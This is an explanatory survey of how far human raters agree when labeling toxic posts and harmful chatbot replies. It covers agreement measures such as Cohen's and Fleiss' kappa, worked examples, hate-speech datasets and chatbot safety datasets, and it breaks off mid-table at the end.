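# How Far Human Raters Agree on Harmful and Toxic Text, and Why They Disagree

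## What does it mean for raters to agree that a text is harmful?

Raters label harmful text by judging whether online posts or chatbot replies are abusive, dangerous or otherwise damaging. Social media companies use these labels to train and test automatic filters, and chatbot developers use them to check what their systems tell the public. Raters often disagree. For example, one may read a post as a slur that another reads as a joke between friends. But most datasets store only one label per text, so the label's value depends on how many raters chose it and why the others did not.

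### From a text to a label

A labeling project starts by collecting texts. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language. Seventy of them drew on Twitter, now X, and 73 used keyword searches to find texts, which yields far more abuse than random sampling would. Each text is then an item for raters to label. For a chatbot, the item is the reply together with the conversation before it.

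The rater sees a text with a question ("Is this comment toxic?", "Is this reply unsafe?") and a fixed set of answers. In 34 of the 135 datasets, the only answers are yes and no. Another 43 begin with a yes-or-no question and then ask for finer categories. Some projects use graded answers. Of the three corpora in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), one offers no, maybe and yes, another uses a three-level scale of hate speech, and the third uses a five-point scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". The accompanying written instructions may give raters a detailed definition to apply or ask for their own opinion, and disagreement means something different in each case. In 23 of the papers that Wang and colleagues read, the dataset's creators reported no definition.

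Several raters answer the question for each item. Three to five is common, but the number varies. Two of the three graded corpora average about four and about eleven raters per item, and the third mostly has five. Wang and colleagues found that projects that split their items among a larger pool of raters most often use two per item, with about five at the upper end. DICES, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, is unusual in having dozens of raters per item.

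The last step is to merge the raters' answers. The majority label is the one that most raters of an item chose, and 48 of the 135 datasets use a simple majority rule. In 27 others an additional rater from outside the original pool helps decide, in eight the raters meet to discuss disputed items, and in nine the creators discard those items. Some projects instead use an expert label, which specialists set and which then serves as the reference answer. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets of all kinds. Majority voting was again the most common method, used in 34% of the labeling projects, but for 46% the paper did not make clear how the answers were merged. After a majority vote, an item that five raters called toxic looks the same in the finished dataset as one that three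 called toxic and two called not toxic.

### Toxic posts and harmful replies

Toxicity is a property of language and refers to rude, hateful or abusive wording. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adopts a widely used definition that covers comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hate speech is narrower, since it requires a target. The United Nations definition covers attacks on people, or pejorative language about them, because of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity or gender. Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, compared several definitions of hate speech before labeling posts from Myanmar and concluded that no universal one exists. The differences between definitions change how posts are labeled. Facebook's definition,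 as quoted in that paper, covered attacks on people but not on concepts or institutions, so a post that sneers at a religion's doctrine without mentioning its followers would fall outside it but could still easily count as toxic.

Harm from a chatbot is a broader concept than toxicity in posts. A polite reply can still tell someone to take a lethal dose of a medicine or give the wrong date for an election. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) mentions invented facts and overconfident advice among the typical failures of systems that generate text. Raters of chatbot replies therefore have to judge tone, as raters of posts do, and also whether the content is true and what the user might do with it. Some of these judgments require knowledge that the rater may lack. Agreement on toxic posts therefore can't be used to estimate agreement on harmful replies,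 even when raters choose between the same two answers in both tasks.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the raters' labels match. With more than two raters, some papers count only the items on which everyone agrees, and others use the share of rating pairs that match. If four of five raters label an item "toxic", it scores zero by the first method and 0.6 by the second, because six of the ten possible pairs match.

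Either way, raw agreement includes matches that would happen by luck. Two people who flip coins agree on half of all yes-or-no items. Two people who ignore the text and say "safe" nine times out of ten agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, writes it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

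where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each rater kept to their own overall share of each label but handed the labels out at random. To get $p_e$, multiply the two raters' shares for each category and add up the products. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means that the raters match less often than chance would have it. Cohen's kappa is for two raters who label the same items with unordered categories.

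Fleiss' kappa is for three or more raters, with the same number of ratings on every item. The formula has the same form, but $p_o$ becomes the average share of rater pairs that match, and chance agreement is computed from the pooled label shares of all raters. When five raters split three to two on an item, only four of the ten pairs match, so the item contributes 0.4 to the average even though it has a usable majority label. Guides differ on whether the measure suits a fixed panel that rates every item. Kraus and Kroll recommend it for that design, while Klie and colleagues advise against it because the measure assumes that raters are drawn at random for each item.

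Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement among the raters and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is the usual choice when raters skip items, the number of raters varies, or the answers have an order. For ordered answers, the researcher decides how far apart two labels are. *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of hate speech in several languages, treats its three answers as evenly spaced numbers, with 0 for "No", 0.5 for the middle answer, and 1 for "Yes". If disagreement is the squared distance, a clash between "No" and "Yes" counts four times as much as one between "No" and the middle answer, whereas raw agreement counts the two equally.

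The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical ratings, such as a toxicity score from 0 to 100. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, lists six versions. The most important difference for readers is whether the figure describes one rater's score or the average of several. Under the standard Spearman–Brown formula, an ICC of 0.40 for single ratings becomes about 0.77 for the mean of five. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the second makes agreement between individual raters look much higher than it is.

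### The same raw agreement, two kappas

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies "safe" or "unsafe" in each of two datasets, and match on 85 each time. Unsafe replies are about as common as safe ones in the first dataset but rare in the second.

| | Unsafe replies common | Unsafe replies rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "unsafe" | 40 | 3 |
| Both say "safe" | 45 | 82 |
| Only the first rater says "unsafe" | 8 | 8 |
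| Only the second rater says "unsafe" | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.501 | 0.812 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In the first dataset, one rater says "unsafe" 48 times and the other 47 times. Chance agreement is 0.48 × 0.47 + 0.52 × 0.53, or 0.501, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), about 0.70. In the second dataset, the totals are 11 and 10. Chance agreement is 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90, or 0.812, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), about 0.20. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for the same counts are within 0.01 of these values, so the drop is not specific to Cohen's kappa.

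Kappa can also be written as 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreement. The raters disagree on 15 replies in both datasets. In the first, random labeling with the same totals would produce about 50 disagreements, far more than 15. In the second, it would produce only about 19, because two people who almost always say "safe" rarely disagree. The actual 15 is not much lower than that, so kappa is lower than in the first dataset. If the raters in the second dataset had never agreed on "unsafe", with 85 replies that both called safe and the 15 disagreements split the same way, kappa would fall to about −0.08. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports a similar negative kappa alongside high raw agreement.

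*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which two examiners gave matching yes-or-no ratings for 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Of the matches, 52 were "yes" and one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the paper rebalanced the matches to 27 and 26 and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out their complaint that the chance term unrealistically assumes raters always guess. Two careful raters may both say "safe" nine times in ten because nine replies in ten are safe, and the formula still counts most of their matches as luck. This is a fair objection to how the formula treats chance, but the low kappa in the second dataset also reflects real disagreement about which replies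 are unsafe. Of the 18 replies that at least one rater called unsafe, both raters flagged only three, compared with 40 of 55 in the first dataset. Anyone who collects labels to find unsafe replies needs to know this, and a raw agreement of 85% doesn't show it. Kappa and raw agreement are best read together, alongside the share of items that raters flagged.

### What a score can and cannot be compared with

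Papers often translate kappa into words. The most familiar bands come from Landis and Koch in 1977: up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Klie and colleagues, who list several rival schemes, call the boundaries arbitrary conventions with no theoretical foundation. The value of 0.70 in the worked example is "substantial" for Landis and Koch and "fair to good" on another scale, while Krippendorff would draw only tentative conclusions from an alpha of that size. Some of the dataset papers in the review described values below 0.3 as reasonable.

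Bands also imply more precision than small samples provide. With 100 items, a standard 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.20 runs from about −0.07 to 0.47, or from worse than chance to "moderate". Klie and colleagues found no paper that gave a confidence interval for its agreement score. Of the 91 scores calculated from only part of a dataset, 47 used 200 items or fewer.

Agreement scores are not a reliable way to rank datasets. In the worked example, the same raters with the same number of disputes can score 0.70 or 0.20, depending on how much harm the collection contains. Different measures can also rank the same datasets differently. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes a collection of 10,000 posts from the social network Parler, which 112 students scored for hate with a raw agreement of 72% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. The Parler collection has lower raw agreement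 than the second dataset in the table but a much higher kappa.

Agreement scores also depend on the formula and on which items are rated. *AfriHate* (2025), a set of hate speech datasets in African languages, reports values from 0.46 to 0.81 on Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement by the number of categories and ignores how often raters use each one. On that measure, both columns of the table would score 0.70. *AfriHate* suggests that its highest scores, for Kinyarwanda and Twi, may be partly due to people having hand-picked only potentially abusive or hateful tweets. Kraus and Kroll instead chose 50 questions on which two automatic filters had disagreed. They asked 80 people whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer, and got an alpha of 0.21. This lower score does not show that their raters were less careful. Scores can be meaningfully compared only when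 the measure, the answer scale, the mix of items and the number of raters are at least roughly alike.

A high score also doesn't show that the labels are right. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence whose designers had concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but their labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Strict rules had made the labels consistent, but few viewers would group the two shows together. In a labeling project for harmful text, a rule such as "mark every post that contains a swear word as toxic" would produce near-perfect agreement, but it would also label friendly banter that contains swearing as toxic.

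### Four sources of disagreement

A low agreement score also doesn't show why raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues sort the reasons for disagreement over toxicity into four groups: randomness, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions, and differences among the raters. The last group includes differences of opinion, but also gaps in language skill and shortcuts such as scanning for swear words. Only stable differences in judgment count as value differences here. A single round of labels is not enough to separate the four groups. Measuring randomness, for example, requires showing the same item to the same rater again.

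Two raters might disagree about whether a chatbot reply that explains how to pick a lock is harmful. The cause could be rater noise, which is variation that would not recur if the same rater judged the item afresh, as when one of them skims the reply or clicks the wrong button. It could be ambiguous content, meaning that the item supports more than one reasonable reading or sits near the border of a category, as when the conversation doesn't show whether the user is locked out of his own house. It could be unclear instructions, meaning that the rule does not settle the case, as when a ban on "help with crime" doesn't mention general knowledge about locks. Or it could be a value difference, meaning that the raters read the reply and the rule alike but consistently weigh the harm differently, as when one cares more about the possible burglary and the other about the freedom to learn how a lock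 works.

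## How far do raters agree on toxic and hateful posts?

Most kappa and alpha scores for posts from real websites lie between about 0.15 and 0.65. Scores are around 0.9 for short sentences that researchers wrote to be plainly hateful or plainly harmless. Some of that gap comes from the posts themselves, and the rest from how common abuse was in each collection, which answers raters could give and how much training they had.

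### The early record

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, paid workers on Crowdflower, a website for small online jobs, to label 115,737 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. At least ten people rated each comment. The question was "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?", and raters could mark an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted attack, another kind of attack, or none. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45.

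Random clicking is unlikely to be the main reason for the low alpha, because the team worked to remove careless ratings. Workers had to pass a ten-question test, and about a tenth of what they saw afterwards was further test questions. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 70% lost access to the task, which removed roughly the worst 2%. The team also deleted ratings in which one person had marked the same comment as both an attack and not an attack. To choose the wording of the question, they tried several versions on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.

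The choice of comments also affects the score. In a random sample, a majority of raters saw an attack in 0.9% of comments. To get more examples, the team added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of the full collection. Alpha would probably have been lower on the random sample alone, because attacks were rare there.

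*Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) had 40 undergraduates highlight any personal attacks in 1,089 of the same comments, with about four students per comment. Alpha for whole comments was 0.53, slightly higher than the crowd's, but the students saw a stratified sample, which may have contained a different share of attacks.

Agreement on hate speech was lower. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) collected 13,766 German tweets from early 2016 under hashtags that people could use to insult refugees. They removed duplicates, replies, tweets with links and anything they found hard to understand, which left 541. Six of the researchers then judged whether the tweets were hate speech, two people per tweet. Although all six knew the published definitions, alpha was only 0.38.

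The researchers next showed 20 tweets to 56 internet users. Twitter's definition of hateful conduct appeared above every tweet for 25 randomly chosen users, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The definition did change people's answers, with those who saw it wanting to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group.

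Despite the low alpha, the two groups ranked the tweets similarly. Ross and colleagues compared the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech, and the shares had a correlation of 0.895. This is consistent with the low scores for individuals, because under the Spearman–Brown formula, if single ratings have a reliability of 0.25, the average of 25 people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.89. Twenty tweets is a small sample, but the result suggests that groups can largely agree on which tweets are worse even when individuals often disagree about a tweet.

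The largest of the early corpora comes from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes the corpus as roughly two million news comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supported the labeling. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), crowd raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Each comment's toxicity value is the share of its raters who found it toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) counts 7.99% of the comments as toxic.

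A published kappa or alpha for the whole corpus is hard to find, but the toxicity values show how split the raters were on a given comment. If three of ten raters call it toxic, the value is 0.3 and 24 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree, barely more than half. The values are less reliable for comments with few raters. The benchmark paper says that ten people saw each comment and that more than 100 saw some of them, while *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found between 3 and 4,936 raters per comment. With three raters, one "toxic" vote gives a comment a value of 0.33, so it looks much more toxic than a comment with a value of 0.10 that 100 of 1,000 raters called toxic.

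*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) scored rater disagreement from 0 to 1 for the Wikipedia data and for Civil Comments items with at least ten raters. Some of the news comments in Civil Comments had medium or high disagreement, while most Wikipedia comments scored between 0 and 0.1. Low disagreement on most comments is compatible with an alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks, because nearly all raters recognize a harmless remark about an article and they disagree mainly about the few comments that might be attacks.

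### One day of Twitter in eight languages

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled from all 375 million public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, instead of using keyword searches. They drew 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter, or 540,000 in total. They chose two thirds at random and the rest with a preference for tweets that had quickly drawn likes and replies.

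Three trained native speakers labeled every tweet as hate, offensive or neutral. The codebook followed Twitter's policy. A tweet counted as hate only if it attacked a protected group, such as a religion or ethnicity, and other insults and profanity counted as offensive. Each batch of 2,500 tweets contained four examples planted to check the raters, and anyone who missed one had to redo the batch. Fleiss' kappa over all the samples was 0.50.

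Hate made up only 0.29% of tweets on average across the languages, so this kappa mostly reflects whether raters drew the same line between offensive and neutral tweets, not how far they agreed on hate. In a breakdown of 423 tweets whose final label was hate, all three raters had chosen hate for 103, two had for 151, and only one had for 169. The final label therefore did not come from a majority vote for two in five of these tweets. The breakdown may be incomplete, since the main count is 706 hateful tweets. Raters discussed the tweets on which all three differed, and the first author checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful.

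Agreement varied widely by language. Kappa was 0.65 for Turkish, 0.62 for German and 0.51 for French. It was about 0.42 to 0.43 for Indonesian, Arabic and English, 0.38 for Portuguese, and 0.36 for Spanish. In the country samples, kappa was 0.64 for the United States, 0.63 for India, and just over 0.5 for Nigeria and Kenya.

Each sample had its own three raters, so we can't separate differences between languages from differences between small teams of raters. Higher agreement on Turkish tweets than on Spanish ones therefore doesn't show that Turkish speakers share clearer standards. Even in the two samples most alike in language, kappa was 0.64 for American tweets and 0.42 for English-language tweets from anywhere, although the raters followed the same codebook. That gap is about three quarters as wide as the one between Turkish and Spanish. The share of hateful tweets doesn't explain the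 differences in agreement. It was 0.25% for both German and Arabic, but their kappas are almost 0.2 apart. The share of offensive tweets would probably matter more.

For tweets that most raters had labeled hateful, two other raters decided whether the hate was violent, meaning that it threatened or called for physical harm. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.65. Tonneau and colleagues write that agreement is highest for the more extreme forms of hate. But this kappa only measures agreement on which tweets are violent among those already labeled hateful, not how readily raters recognize violent hate in an ordinary stream of posts.

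Raters also marked scams and adult content in part of the data. Average kappa across the languages was 0.71 for adult content but 0.25 for scams, even though raw agreement exceeded 97% for both. Scams were rarer, which lowers kappa, but raters also disagreed more about which tweets were scams. In a subset of 80,000 tweets, at least one rater marked 955 as scams, and all three agreed on only 34 of those. At least one rater marked 2,037 as adult content, and all three agreed on 797 of those.

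Scores for toxicity in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, are in the same region, at 0.32 to 0.60.

### Test cases written to be clear

For *HATECHECK* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 3,901 short English sentences to test automatic hate speech filters. They intended each sentence to be clearly hateful or clearly not. "I hate immigrants" is hateful, for example, and "I love immigrants" is not. Some sentences are easy for people but harder for software, such as one that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Five of the ten trained raters labeled each sentence, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.93.

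At least four of the five raters chose the intended label for 3,879 cases, or 99.4%. The researchers then dropped the other 22, along with 151 that came from the same sentence templates. The 0.93 was calculated before they dropped these cases, so it includes the disputed ones. But when the researchers decided what to write, they had already left out types of content on which their sources did not broadly agree, including humor. One campaigner they interviewed said of hateful jokes that "it's a value judgment thing".

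Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *HATEMOJI*, built a similar test with 3,930 cases in which emoji carry or disguise the hate. The three raters had experience with hate speech and received detailed guidelines and training. In the first round, 289 cases drew disagreement or complaints that the text was unrealistic. The researchers interviewed the raters to separate mistakes from faulty cases, then replaced 119 cases they judged ambiguous or unrealistic. Agreement on the final set was 0.85 on Randolph's kappa, with chance agreement fixed at one half. The HateCheck result is about 0.94 on the same measure, so the emoji cases were somewhat harder even after the replacements.

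These results rule out the explanation that scores are low on natural posts because "hateful" is too vague for anyone to apply consistently. Trained people almost always agree that a sentence is hateful when it openly attacks a protected group. The results don't show how many real posts are that clear. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and need no knowledge of an earlier conversation, and the researchers excluded the kinds of content people were most likely to dispute. The test also involves fewer separate decisions than its size suggests, because 3,495 cases come from 460 templates. A rater who considers one template hateful when it names Muslims will probably say the same when it names women or disabled people.

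### Prevalence, answer options and training

Two formulas can also give very different scores for the same ratings. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) used classifiers to find possibly hateful tweets. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for small paid tasks, then labeled each tweet. Raw agreement was 72%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.16, while Gwet's AC1, which is designed to be less sensitive to rare categories, was 0.58.

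The difference lies in how each measure estimates chance. With two answers, if raters say "hateful" a share $p$ of the time, the two estimates are

$$p_e^{\text{Fleiss}} = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad p_e^{\text{Gwet}} = 2p(1-p)$$

A share of about 0.21 reproduces both published scores. At that share, chance agreement is 67% for Fleiss' kappa and 33% for AC1, so the observed 72% agreement is only slightly above chance by Fleiss' kappa but well above it by AC1.

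For unordered answers, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are close enough to share a column.

| Source | Items | Raters per item | Answers | Share positive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Wikipedia comments | 10 or more crowd workers | Attack or not | 11.7% | 0.45 (alpha) |
| Ross and colleagues | German tweets about refugees | 2 researchers | Hate or not | Not reported | 0.38 (alpha) |
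| Ross and colleagues | 20 of these tweets | 25 or 31 internet users | Yes or no; six-point scale | 33–40% hate | 0.18–0.29 (alpha) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Tweets found by classifiers | 3 crowd workers | Hate or not | 14.1% | 0.16 (Fleiss) |
| Tonneau and colleagues | One day of tweets | 3 trained native speakers | Hate, offensive, neutral | 0.29% hate | 0.50 (Fleiss) |
| Röttger and colleagues | Written test cases | 5 trained raters | Hate or not | 68% | 0.93 (Fleiss) |

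Prevalence may explain part of the gap between the last row and the others, because two thirds of the HateCheck cases are hateful. By a rough calculation, raters would reach a kappa of 0.93 at that prevalence if each were wrong about 1.5% of the time. If raters with the same error rate labeled a collection in which 11.7% of items were attacks, as in the Wikipedia data, their kappa would fall only to about 0.86, still far above 0.45. Prevalence therefore explains little of that gap, and most of it must come from harder posts, less training or a less settled question. But in a yes-or-no task where only 0.29% of items were hateful, the same raters would get about 0.15, so a low score on a random sample of tweets can come from very few mistakes. The calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely on hateful and harmless items, which may not be true.

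The effect of the number of answer options is harder to assess. Extra options give raters more ways to differ, and Fleiss' kappa counts a near miss as full disagreement. This may partly explain the low Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 that *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites from earlier work, for 20,000 tweets rated on a four-point toxicity scale. But a third option doesn't always lower the score. Raters agreed more on the three-way labels in the 2026 Twitter study than on the yes-or-no labels of Rahman and Ross. In the survey by Ross and colleagues, the same people answered questions with two options and with six about the same tweets, and every score was below 0.3. The questions also differed in content, so even this survey doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options.

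Raters with training have the highest scores in the table, which fits the idea that training helps. In another example, from *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two people labeled 100 Reddit comments for personal attacks and agreed on 96, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, well above the 0.45 for attacks on Wikipedia. They had a written list of what counted as an attack, from vulgar insults to accusations of ignorance, and a rule for borderline rudeness. But 100 comments is a small sample, and one of the two raters was the paper's first author, who presumably knew the rules unusually well.

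Expertise without common rules seems to help less. The researchers who labeled the refugee tweets knew the definitions, but they judged the tweets "based on our previous expertise", and their agreement was only 0.38. Common rules don't guarantee agreement either. All twelve teams in the Twitter study used the same codebook and had to pass the same attention checks, but their kappas still ranged from 0.36 to 0.65.

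## How far do raters agree on harmful chatbot replies?

In three datasets from 2024 to 2026, people who labeled chatbot replies for harm reached kappas between 0.50 and 0.67, which is in the upper part of the range for toxic posts. One team of two raters reported about 0.9. People who picked the more harmful of two replies agreed on just over 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

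### What the rater judges

A harmful prompt (the message a user types) doesn't always get a harmful reply from a chatbot. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One chatbot refuses and offers advice for people who can't get into their own network. Another starts to list the steps, and only this second reply is harmful.

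To find out how often prompt labels and reply labels differ, one study put about 6,000 prompts, already labeled in their source datasets, to seven freely downloadable models. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labeled the replies. Prompt and reply labels matched on 50.46% of the 41,944 pairs, for a kappa of only 0.06. About half of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 3.66% of the replies complied with a malicious request. The two labels describe different things, so the mismatch doesn't show that raters disagreed with each other. In some of the source datasets, "malicious" meant an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions, whether or not the user wanted anything dangerous.

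Other projects ask raters about the exchange as a whole. In *BeaverTails*, a dataset of questions and answers, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) told raters to call an exchange safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm or financial crime. An exchange that starts with a dangerous question can still be safe if the answer steers the user away from harm. In practice the task is close to labeling replies, since the same question can appear in both safe and unsafe exchanges.

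In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had raters judge separately whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply refused the request and whether the reply was harmful. Refusal needs its own label because a chatbot can refuse a harmless request. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a refusal and a correct answer should both be labelled harmless.

A rater can also compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the more harmful one. Developers use such choices to train chatbots, but a choice doesn't show whether either reply is harmful, since both could be polite refusals or instructions for making poison.

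### Choosing the more harmful of two replies

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons of this kind. Crowd workers chatted with a model and tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" and "helpful" meant. They chose workers by the quality of their writing, not by how well their choices matched anyone else's.

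Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time. With two options and chance agreement at 50%, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. The figure is often useful as a warning about training data, but it doesn't measure agreement on harm, because the sample came from a collection of roughly 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If the sample had the same mix, only about 100 of the 320 were about harm. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because a model they had trained to predict the workers' choices scored several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set.

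The 63% looks even lower given that the collection left out comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference, so the researchers were disagreeing with choices that workers had made with some conviction. But the worker had led the conversation and knew what he or she was trying to get the chatbot to do, which a researcher reading it afterwards might not have seen.

Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. One of these was *InstructGPT*, OpenAI's project to make a language model follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening alone can't explain why both rates were higher than Anthropic's.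 But both groups compared replies for general quality on a wide range of requests, and their rates measure agreement among hired raters, while the 63% is agreement between researchers and a crowd.

For the BeaverTails dataset, Ji and colleagues report separate agreement rates of 60.91% for harmlessness and 62.39% for helpfulness. More than 70 crowd workers helped label the data. They first judged each exchange on its own, then ranked several replies to the same prompt, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. Some of the prompts came from Anthropic's collection of 38,961 attacks, which *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) introduced. Those attacks had produced replies ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical advice.

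The 61% agreement rate for harmlessness is surprisingly low. Raters saw whether each reply had been labelled safe or unsafe in the first stage, and a rule placed every safe reply above every unsafe one. Raters who followed this rule and guessed between replies with the same label would reach 61% agreement if only 22% of pairs contained one safe and one unsafe reply. Such pairs were probably more common, because the dataset is 45% safe and 55% unsafe. Perhaps raters worked from different first-stage labels, or the rate measures agreement on rankings of several replies, which would be a stricter test than agreement on pairs.

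Similar replies are also harder to compare. Two raters can agree that both replies are unsafe and still disagree about which is worse. Raters who agree on 61% of comparisons could therefore agree much more often on whether a reply is harmful.

### Labeling one exchange at a time

The same BeaverTails workers matched on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe labels. The larger release has 333,963 labels for 99,734 exchanges, or about 3.34 per exchange. An earlier release of 30,207 exchanges had only one rater per exchange, so nobody could measure agreement. Unsafe exchanges make up just over half of the dataset, which puts chance agreement at about 51%. If 81.68% is the share of rater pairs that matched, kappa is about 0.63. The raters had at least a college-level education, and a quality control department rechecked their work, so the labels are not a general crowd's first impressions.

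*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the successor to BeaverTails, is less informative about human agreement. It contains safety labels for 265,000 exchanges in 19 harm categories, with the unsafe ones graded minor, moderate or severe. It also contains 166,800 comparisons, some of which rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness while others combine the two. A team of 28 full-time workers labeled the data together with AI. The researchers write that this made the labels more consistent than in BeaverTails, but they don't report by how much in the main text. Even a large improvement wouldn't show that people agreed more with each other, because using a model to help produce or check labels makes them more uniform by itself.

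Consistent labels can also change when the rules do. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on safety filters that can adapt to new policies, checked PKU-SafeRLHF against rules modeled on those of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Labels changed mainly in borderline cases, where a reply gave neutral factual information that someone could use to cause harm. A rater who called such a reply safe under the original rules was not necessarily wrong.

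WildGuardMix, the dataset that Rao and colleagues built, can be used to compare agreement on prompts with agreement on replies in the same exchanges. Only the test set has labels from several people. Three crowd workers labeled each of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs and could answer "unsure". To take part, workers had to match the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. The implied raw agreement in the last column is a rough calculation from kappa and the final labels, and ignores "unsure" answers.

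| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Share of "yes" among final labels | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 0.55 | 46% | 78% |
| Does the reply refuse? | 0.72 | 34% | 88% |
| Is the reply harmful? | 0.50 | 17% | 86% |

Raters agreed most on whether the chatbot had refused a request, probably because a reader can usually see this without deciding how dangerous the content is. Kappa for harmfulness was lower for replies (0.50) than for prompts (0.55), but raters probably gave matching answers more often on replies. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was higher for replies because most of them were harmless. The lower kappa is therefore not evidence that people find harmful replies harder to recognize than harmful prompts.

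The screening probably raised all three scores, since it excluded people whose judgments differed most from the researchers'. After rating, the team took the majority label for each item, dropped items on which no two raters agreed, and manually inspected those on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, differed from the human label. The finished test set therefore shows less disagreement than the individual ratings did.

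### Two raters, one much readier to see harm

Mishra and colleagues compared their automated labels with human labels on 1,050 prompt and reply pairs, 150 from each of the seven models. Two human raters and the automated judge each labeled whether the reply complied with a malicious intent. All three labels matched on 948 pairs, or 90.29%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.72. But one human rater marked 161 pairs as harmful, and the other marked 103.

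The two people alone agreed on 92.57% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.664. From this rate and the two totals, we can work out how their labels overlapped:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
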